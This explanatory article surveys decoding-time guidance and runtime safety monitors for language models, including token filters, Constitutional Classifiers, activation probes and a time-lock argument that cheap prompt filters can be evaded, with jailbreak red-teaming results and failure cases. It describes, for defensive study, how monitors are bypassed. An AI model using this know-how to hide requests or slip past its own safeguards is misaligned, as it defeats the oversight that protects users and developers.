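| Guidance | Preparation, in passes | Extra passes per token | Answers before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tokens | 0.3 billion | 2 | 16 million |
| Every token | 0.3 billion | 10 | 3.2 million |
| Best-of-8 with an existing reward model | none | 15 | 2.2 million |

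A service that gives a million answers a day would pass the first figure in just over two weeks, while a research group that needs a thousand a day would take 44 years. A smaller value model raises the number of answers needed to break even, and Hu and colleagues found that a value model with 4 billion weights could guide models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to waiting time. ARGS needs far fewer passes than best-of-64, but in Lin and Zhang's timings it took slightly longer on short answers, at 212 minutes against 201 for 100 requests. Best-of-64 can generate its answers in parallel, while ARGS needs scores before it can add each token.

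Guidance is also easier to adjust. Without any new training, Mudgal and colleagues combined value functions for several rewards and applied one to a language model it had not been trained with. Without guidance, a developer who is still deciding what to reward, or how strongly, would have to retrain the model after each change.

Once the choice is settled, the developer can train the model on its own guided answers. Meta did this with Llama 2, fine-tuning it on best-of-*N* winners, and several groups have since developed more exact ways to copy the best-of-*N* probabilities into the weights. With the assumptions above, producing 100,000 best-of-8 answers takes about 0.5 billion passes, and training on them three times takes about 0.3 billion. Once the trained model has produced about 170,000 answers, this has used less compute than continuing to run best-of-8. However, training also copies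 any mistakes of the reward model into the weights, and the developer can no longer remove them by turning the guidance down.

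## Filtering tokens with a safety classifier during generation

Developers who care about a yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer is safe, can guide the model with a classifier instead of a reward model, which grades answers on a scale. The classifier estimates, from the text so far, how likely the finished answer is to have that property. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that intervenes only when a token looks likely to lead to an unsafe reply. In one test, it cut unsafe replies by more than half and left 44% of all replies unchanged. But the tests covered only short replies and did not compare the filter with a fine-tuned model.

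### From Bayes' rule to new token probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a token in a text that will turn out to have the wanted property:

new probability = original probability × classifier's probability ÷ total

The classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the property if the model adds a given token. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model is choosing between three tokens and the property is safety.

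| Original probability | Probability of a safe ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.62, which is the chance of a safe ending without guidance if the classifier is accurate. This method is reward guidance with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward and β set to 1. Lowering β to 0.5 would square the classifier's probability and change the new probabilities to 0.84, 0.16 and 0.004.

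### Early methods for text and images

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied this idea in several ways that require different levels of access to the generating model. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which adjusts the activations stored from earlier text before generating each token, instead of comparing candidate tokens. It makes 3 to 10 small adjustments, each in the direction that most raises the classifier's probability. Finding that direction requires backpropagating through the language model, so the user needs its weights. Following only the classifier would soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the original model.

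*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) steers generation without computing gradients, using a small language model trained on labelled texts. The small model runs twice for each new token, once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. If it gives a token a probability of 0.05 under "non-toxic" and 0.20 under "toxic", and the text so far favours neither label, then by Bayes' rule the text with that token added has a 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%, chance of being non-toxic. Two runs cover the whole vocabulary, while an ordinary classifier would need a run for every candidate token. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, generation took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM.

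*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text how the finished text would be labelled. It cuts each training text off at every possible point and gives each piece the label of the whole. During generation, the classifier rescores the 200 most likely next tokens, so the method needs only the language model's logits. In one test, GPT-2 had to write a second line for couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, with the right metre and rhyme and a proper ending. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the checker was rather narrow. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44 with both FUDGE and fine-tuning.

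Image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Pixels vary continuously, so there is no list of candidates to rescore. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, instead trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradients to find which pixel changes would make the wanted label more likely. They then shifted each step in that direction. A stronger shift gives more convincing but less varied images.

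Classifier-free guidance needs neither a classifier nor its gradients. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a diffusion model with the label left out at random, so that it could predict the noise in an image with or without a label. They then exaggerated the difference:

guided prediction = (1 + *w*) × prediction with label − *w* × prediction without label

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.6 and 0.5, and *w* is 2, the guided prediction is 0.8. The difference between the predictions replaces the classifier's gradient. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) describes this as the standard method and proposes a way to avoid the special training.

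Ho and Salimans were partly worried that classifier guidance might score well because it fools classifiers, including those that researchers use to measure image quality. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could increase the guidance about tenfold without producing images that merely fooled classifiers. The same worry applies to any text filter whose training labels and test scores come from the same judge.

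### A filter with a threshold

Reweighting by Bayes' rule changes the probabilities at almost every token, even in replies that would have been safe anyway. This can alter a reply's style or make it less helpful for no benefit. Einbinder and colleagues replace the reweighting with a threshold, *c*:

1. The model draws a token as usual.
2. A probe reads the model's activations with that token added and estimates the probability that the finished reply will be safe.
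3. If the estimate is at least *c*, the token stays.
4. Otherwise, the model draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it keeps the one with the highest estimate.

In the example above, a threshold of 0.4 removes the third token and changes the other probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. A threshold of 0.05 changes nothing. Among rules that never pick a token below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

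The probe is a small three-layer network. To train it, the researchers used the model to generate 16 or 24 replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and the probe learned to predict that label from the activations at every token. The researchers checked 280 of the labels and agreed with 91% of them.

### A limit on unnecessary changes

If the estimates were exact, the filter could never lower the average chance of a safe reply. There would also be a limit on how many safe replies it disturbs. Suppose a model without the filter writes 1,000 replies to a prompt, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe, and the threshold is 0.3. At least 70% of the replies that fall below the threshold must end up unsafe, because that is what an estimate below 0.3 means. Since there are only 100 unsafe replies, at most 143 can fall below it, and at most 43 of those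 are safe. The filter would therefore disturb no more than 4.8% of the safe replies. In general, for a prompt with a probability *p* of a safe reply,

share of safe replies disturbed ≤ *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The limit doesn't depend on the length of the reply. Raising the threshold to 0.8 raises it to 44%.

The probe's estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They take safe replies that the model wrote without the filter and find the lowest estimate in each. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share, α, of these minimums falls below it. If α is 0.25 and there are 860 safe replies, about 215 of the minimums may fall below the threshold. On average, the filter will then disturb no more than a quarter of safe replies to similar prompts, however poor the probe is.

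This guarantee protects safe replies from interference but doesn't limit how many unsafe ones get through. With a poor probe, the threshold would have to be so low that the filter would catch few unsafe replies. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but attackers have an incentive to write prompts that don't.

### Safety, helpfulness and speed

The researchers tested the filter on three small open-weight models. The table shows results for prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations published by Anthropic. Without the filter, 84% of replies were safe.

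| α | Safe replies | Helpful replies | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The strictest limit on interference gave no measurable gain in safety. At α = 0.45, the share of unsafe replies fell from 16% to 6.5%. But the share of safe replies altered closely followed α in these tests, so for every 100 replies, the filter probably altered about 38 safe ones to prevent roughly 10 unsafe ones. That is a lot for interference described as "minimal", although many of the altered replies may be just as good.

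The share of helpful replies was 5 points lower at α = 0.45 than at the lowest α, and 8 points lower at the highest α. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller drop could be due to chance, but the steady decline suggests that filtering does reduce helpfulness. However, the judge counted refusals to help with crimes as unhelpful, so a safety filter should cause some decline.

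Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which accepts or rejects tokens with a probability that depends on their score. All four methods used the same probe. The filter kept replies much closer to the original model's, and only the filter left any unchanged. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to the others' or better on two datasets, and no better on the third. Speeds were also similar. Checking a token adds little computation, since the model has to process it anyway before writing the next one, but the work on rejected tokens is wasted.

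The filter also produced more safe replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers added random errors to the estimates. An error affects the filter's decision only if it moves a token across the threshold. However, the researchers ran controlled decoding at its weakest setting, which could change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most 22%, so it had little chance of improving safety much.

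None of these tests shows whether the filter is better than fine-tuning. The probe needs 80,000 or 120,000 judged replies per dataset, and a developer could instead fine-tune the model on the safe ones. The same Llama model judged both the training replies and the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. The tests didn't include jailbreaks. Only someone with access to the model's activations can use the filter.

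### Steering vectors that change as little as possible

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, pursue the same aim with steering vectors. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector at each position in the answer, just before the model computes its logits. For each prompt, MISVO starts with all vectors at zero and adjusts them over 16 or 32 rounds. In each round, the model writes 16 or 32 answers, a reward model or a set of software tests scores them, and MISVO moves the vectors towards the better answers. The user then gets the best answer found.

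A penalty discourages vectors that change the token probabilities a lot. For small changes, the KL divergence at each token is approximately

½ × variance of the changes in the logits

with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding 1 to every logit costs nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.125, while doing the same for a token with a probability of 0.001 costs only 0.0005. A penalty on the length of the vector would miss this difference.

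The tests covered computer programs and answers to everyday questions, but not safety. MISVO had or tied for the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. The table gives more detail on one model with 1.2 billion weights. AISP, in the table, is a rival method that also steers just before the logits.

| Method | Reward | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
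| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |

The penalty reduced drift by more than two thirds without lowering the reward. But choosing from 256 answers has a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, by the formula for best-of-*N*. That figure isn't strictly comparable with MISVO's, because Entesari and colleagues measured KL only along texts that the original model wrote. Even so, MISVO seems minimally invasive only compared with other steering methods. It also took about twice as long as best-of-256 and used three times as much memory. For the everyday questions, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so the gains may partly come from exploiting its flaws.

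MISVO makes sense when the goal changes between requests and a better answer is worth waiting a minute or more for. Value-filtered decoding suits a fixed rule that most replies already follow, since it can leave those replies unchanged.

### Danger at the end of a reply

Suppose a model is writing about chemistry, and 95% of the ways it might continue are harmless. The correct estimate of the probability that the text will stay harmless is 0.95, and the filter rightly does nothing. If the text later turns towards something dangerous, the estimate should fall, and the filter can still reject the token that causes the drop. With exact estimates, this would work even at the last token, provided that a safe alternative existed.

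Real probes miss some of these turns. With a cut-off of 0.5 on HH-RLHF, the probe detected 70% of unsafe replies from their first quarter and 69% from their last. On another dataset, BeaverTails, it detected 53% and 59%. These are averages over a quarter of a reply, so they don't show how quickly the probe detects a single dangerous sentence. Einbinder and colleagues suggest that training on judgements of both partial and finished replies could make the filter more accurate.

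The filter also can't remove text it has already accepted, whereas a classifier that checks the whole response can still block it. Sometimes the filter makes the response worse. In one example, a user asked about petrol bombs. The unfiltered model moved on to legal alternatives, but the filtered reply began to describe what such a bomb contains. The replacement token had passed the threshold, but passing only meant that a safe ending was likely.

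### Harmless text with alarming words

A filter that predicts whether the finished answer will be safe should handle alarming words better than a list of banned words. In an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program, the word "kill" nearly always leads to a harmless ending, so a good estimate of the answer's safety stays high.

The training labels can undo this advantage. Einbinder and colleagues had their judge mark any reply containing a slur as unsafe, even if it quoted the word to explain why it was offensive. A moderator who asked what an insult meant could therefore get an evasive answer. The limit on unnecessary changes wouldn't help, because it counts only disturbances to replies the judge marks safe. The researchers also didn't report separate results for harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the false positive rate on these is unknown.

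### Long reasoning before an answer

The probe's length test covered replies of up to about 2,000 characters, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Even within that range, the probe was less accurate on longer replies. It ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 98.5% of the time for the shortest quarter of replies and between 90% and 92% of the time for the rest.

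The probe also has more chances to make an error in a long text. If it wrongly rejects one token in 10,000, independently each time, it will disturb 3% of safe 300-token replies but 63% of safe 10,000-token replies. A developer would have to set the threshold again using long replies, and would probably end up with one too low to catch much.

Reasoning also often mentions a danger in order to avoid it. A filter that misclassifies this as the start of a harmful answer could remove the reasoning that would have led to a refusal. The developer could filter only the final answer, but by then the reasoning may have made a harmful answer so likely that few of the 40 candidates at each step would lead to a safe one.

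## Constitutional Classifiers: monitors that read the conversation

Constitutional Classifiers, the runtime monitors that Anthropic introduced in February 2025, stop an answer if it becomes dangerous but don't change its wording as a token filter does. The first version reduced the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by almost a quarter. The second version, from January 2026, adds only about 1%, largely because a linear probe on the model's own activations does most of the screening. Attackers have had some success against both versions, and there is a mathematical argument that a filter that uses little compute and reads only text can't catch everything.

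### From written rules to two classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned such rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests for each category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
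2. Language models and other software varied these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model wrote new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
4. The researchers added harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifiers would learn to leave ordinary questions alone.

They then fine-tuned two language models on this data. One classifies the user's input. As the answer streams to the user, the other estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Like FUDGE, it learns from partial texts, each labelled according to the complete text. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

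Once a high score has stopped an answer, later low scores can't restart it, so during training the researchers gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third counts as 0.7.

### Results of the first version

The best-known test with human attackers used a prototype that was too strict to release, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. No single attack produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

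The reward was for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic concentrates on these because making a weapon takes many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues present a slightly more elaborate version of this calculation as an illustration, but real attackers can also fill gaps from other sources.

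Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited it to chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That rise could be due to chance, but the researchers found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry.

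The 86% figure understates how well refusal training works against attacks in general, because the researchers had dropped any prompt that failed on a model without safety training. They also replayed a sample of the human testers' attempts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these, and one with refusal training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier to the refusal-trained model cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The researchers tested the classifiers only on a model with refusal training, so these results don't show how well the classifiers would work alone.

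In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a model guarded by the classifiers for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, in about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

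### Reading the question and answer together

The first design used one classifier for the question and another for the answer, so neither could compare the two. An answer can look harmless by itself but be dangerous in the context of the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried an exchange classifier, which first scores the input and then scores the growing answer together with the input, a batch of tokens at a time. Their existing input classifier did this well without special training. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older design because a larger model now processed the answers.

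Paid testers (red-teamers) tried to get both systems to answer eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 attempts, four of them universal. They found two in the exchange classifier over 226,000 attempts, one of them universal. Finding a universal jailbreak took 27 hours on average against the older design and 100 hours against the exchange classifier.

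The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by more than half, but the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The improvement is plausible because the new design fixes a known weakness, but the red-teaming alone doesn't establish it.

Attacks that get past a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers measured how two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Someone following instructions obtained this way would often go wrong, although the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

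### What a cascade costs

An exchange classifier is expensive if it has to process every conversation. In a cascade, a cheap first stage screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a better second stage. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computation but doesn't lead to a refusal, so the first stage can afford to make many. The total is

cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost

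In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per conversation, the total is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so it was the obvious place to save more. The final system replaces it with a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

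This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving the researchers report. The table compares all four systems. The "older design" is the researchers' own newer version of the 2025 system.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
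| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4, and 40 times less than the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four systems. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Newer models and better software also contributed. An updated second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three in the 5.4-fold reduction between the exchange classifier and the cascade.

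The drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, but the newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. At 0.05%, it would refuse 500 requests in a million, some of which may be harmful.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours red-teaming the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have been expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so finding one is no real evidence that the final system is more secure. The result is better evidence that Anthropic cut the computation to an eighth without an obvious loss of protection. The bounty programme had also missed weaknesses before. It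 found no jailbreak of the earlier cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why a probe can replace a classifier

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation itself, whereas a probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

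*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compared the two approaches in 2025 using prompts about biological weapons. The results below give the computation each method uses as a percentage of the guarded model's computation. The percentages for the three monitors are only illustrative because the true figures are confidential.

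| Monitor | Extra computation | How well it detects harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About as well as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The two probes differ only in how they combine the tokens' scores. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which four in a row score 1 and the rest score 0. One probe averages all the scores, which gives 0.04. The other keeps a moving average, adding half of each new score to half of the previous average, and uses the highest value it reaches, which is 0.94 at the fourth dangerous token.

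The final system's probe also scores the answer, which makes it harder to train. Two conversations may start in the same harmless way before one turns dangerous. Because each label covers a whole conversation, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared beginning a 50% probability of being dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token in proportion to *e* to the power of its score. A token with a score of 2 then counts 148 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can keep its scores low until the danger appears. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training, which stops a single odd token from setting off an alarm.

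On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, this probe was nearly as good as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, and a combination did better than either one. In the final system, the score for a case that reaches the second stage is

0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

where both scores are logits, so positive numbers point to harm.

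Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with averages in prompts of up to a million tokens. A simple averaging probe missed 99% of such requests in these prompts, while a redesigned one missed 3%. Passing only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything and gave a slightly lower error rate, although the margins of error overlap.

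A probe can outperform a large model that reads the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam, labelling each request, action or explanation separately instead of giving a whole conversation one label. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and the large language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%, but needed an extra GPU.

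### Where probes go wrong

Detecting a dangerous topic is easier than telling misuse from legitimate work on that topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests this distinction with 70 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one. In these tests, probes that separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well could still block legitimate work or miss harmful requests. Suppose the harmful request in one pair scores 0.9 and its harmless partner 0.7, while another pair scores 0.6 and 0.4. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the harmless request that scored 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 misses the harmful request that scored 0.6.

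Attackers can also optimise inputs to evade monitors. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but in 2025 its researchers Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. The later red-teaming is reassuring on this point, but Google's results are less so. Google's chosen probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had reworded as jailbreaks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

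Replaying old attacks can't show how well a monitor holds up against attackers who adapt to it. In one replay, Alfano and colleagues estimated that their probe would cut the attack success rate on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had no chance to respond to the probe. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested advanced models for two years, found that safeguards were improving but every system was still open to some form of bypass, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

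### Can a weaker filter ever be enough?

These failures might be engineering problems that better training would solve. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that some of them are unavoidable for a filter on prompts. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some prompts lead the model to give harmful answers.
2. The filter works from outside. Its developers can try prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations.
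3. The filter uses much less computation than the model.
4. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, and these are highly varied.
5. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Gluch, give three reasons for the third premise, which may otherwise look chosen to guarantee the result. A filter as capable as the model could replace the model. Making that filter safe would also be no easier than making the model safe. Finally, the theorem doesn't rule out equally capable filters, because reasoning about them would require looking inside the model.

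In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the solver squares a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. Starting from 2 with *n* = 33, five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, and because (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, they can replace the exponent 32 with its remainder after division by 20, which is 12. Dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. With a huge *n* and billions of squarings, the puzzle's creator, who knows the factors of *n*, can find the answer quickly, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

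In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers. A program that writes varied prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words, so if it uses these instead, the resulting prompt looks ordinary. A model built for the purpose can recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. It must accept both or reject both, and the fourth premise rules out rejecting them.

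The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof builds a special model that looks for hidden requests, which shows that no low-compute prompt filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. As Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, it doesn't show that any particular, honestly trained model is vulnerable. Ordinary models may still have a related weakness. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), two filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and up to 88% and 92% of versions inspired by the theorem. The filters were small, with 8 and 2 billion weights, so their limited ability may explain part of the failure.

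Hiding the request is also not enough if another monitor checks the answer. Ball and colleagues' second theorem, on filters that check answers, holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. But it assumes that neither the filter nor the model can work out whether an answer is harmful, as might be true of a business plan with distant consequences. It therefore has little bearing on clear instructions for making a weapon, which a competent classifier can recognise.

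Probes avoid the second premise because they read the model's activations. They also make the third less important, since a probe does little computation itself but can use the results of the model's. If the model uncovers a hidden request, the probe may be able to detect this in the activations. The theorem therefore neither rules out nor guarantees an effective probe. The activations might take a form that the probe never learned to recognise, and circuit-breaking has shown that training can disrupt the directions that other tools rely on. A probe that reads only the prompt, like Google's, could also finish before the model has uncovered the request.

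Anthropic's final system brings back some of the weakness of an outside filter, because its second stage includes a classifier that reads only text. If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the system would let the answer continue even though the probe had flagged it.

### Monitors compared with refusal training

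A developer can update a monitor without changing the model. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add rules to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Teaching the model itself to refuse would mean changing its weights, which could affect its other behaviour. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues decided against training their monitor into the main model for this reason, and because the monitor would be harder to fix later. A probe depends more on the model than a separate classifier does, since changing the model's weights changes its activations and the developer may have to retrain the probe.

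A developer can also set a monitor's threshold by measurement. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. For example, refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Refusal training has no equivalent setting, so a developer whose model refuses too often has to retrain it, or steer it and risk weakening the refusals that matter.

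A monitor covers only the dangers its developer has written down. Anthropic's classifiers were built to detect content about weapons, so they would not block a request for help harassing someone, which refusal training might handle. A model can also explain why it is refusing and offer safe help with part of a request, while a classifier can only stop the answer.

Monitors also depend on the software around them. During the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but the system still sent users up to 128 more tokens, which the model would not have written if it had refused.

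## Claude Fable 5: one model released with and without runtime safeguards

A runtime monitor can trigger a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model, instead of cutting the answer off. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic used fallback to release one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers passed certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights and fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it. Over the next two months Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards three times without releasing a new model. Runtime safeguards had also let the company weaken some answers without telling users, a policy it dropped within 48 hours.

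### Two products from one set of weights

The new model is very good at attacking software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on both products, describes a test in which models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Sending such requests to Opus 4.8 instead therefore removes most of the added danger.

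In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the three areas that would trigger a visible fallback. The first was cybersecurity, where the model could make attacks easier and cheaper. The second was biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the new model had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could help someone design a dangerous virus, so most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus. The third was distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers and may then release it without safeguards.

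The cyber safeguard follows the two-stage design of the newer Constitutional Classifiers. When it flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers instead and the user sees a notice. For developers using the API, the safeguard blocks flagged requests and returns a reason by default, but developers can choose automatic fallback instead.

Fallback makes a false positive less harmful. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between the two models, so the developer can flag more requests. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate must vary widely between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist at launch would have seen one on most work requests.

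Outside these areas, both products depend on refusal training and behave alike. On a broad set of harmful requests, Fable gave harmless responses 96.9% of the time and Mythos 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

The classifiers can also be slow to act in long tasks. In another test of software attacks, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Fable worked on the task until the attempt was flagged, though the early turns may have been harmless preparation.

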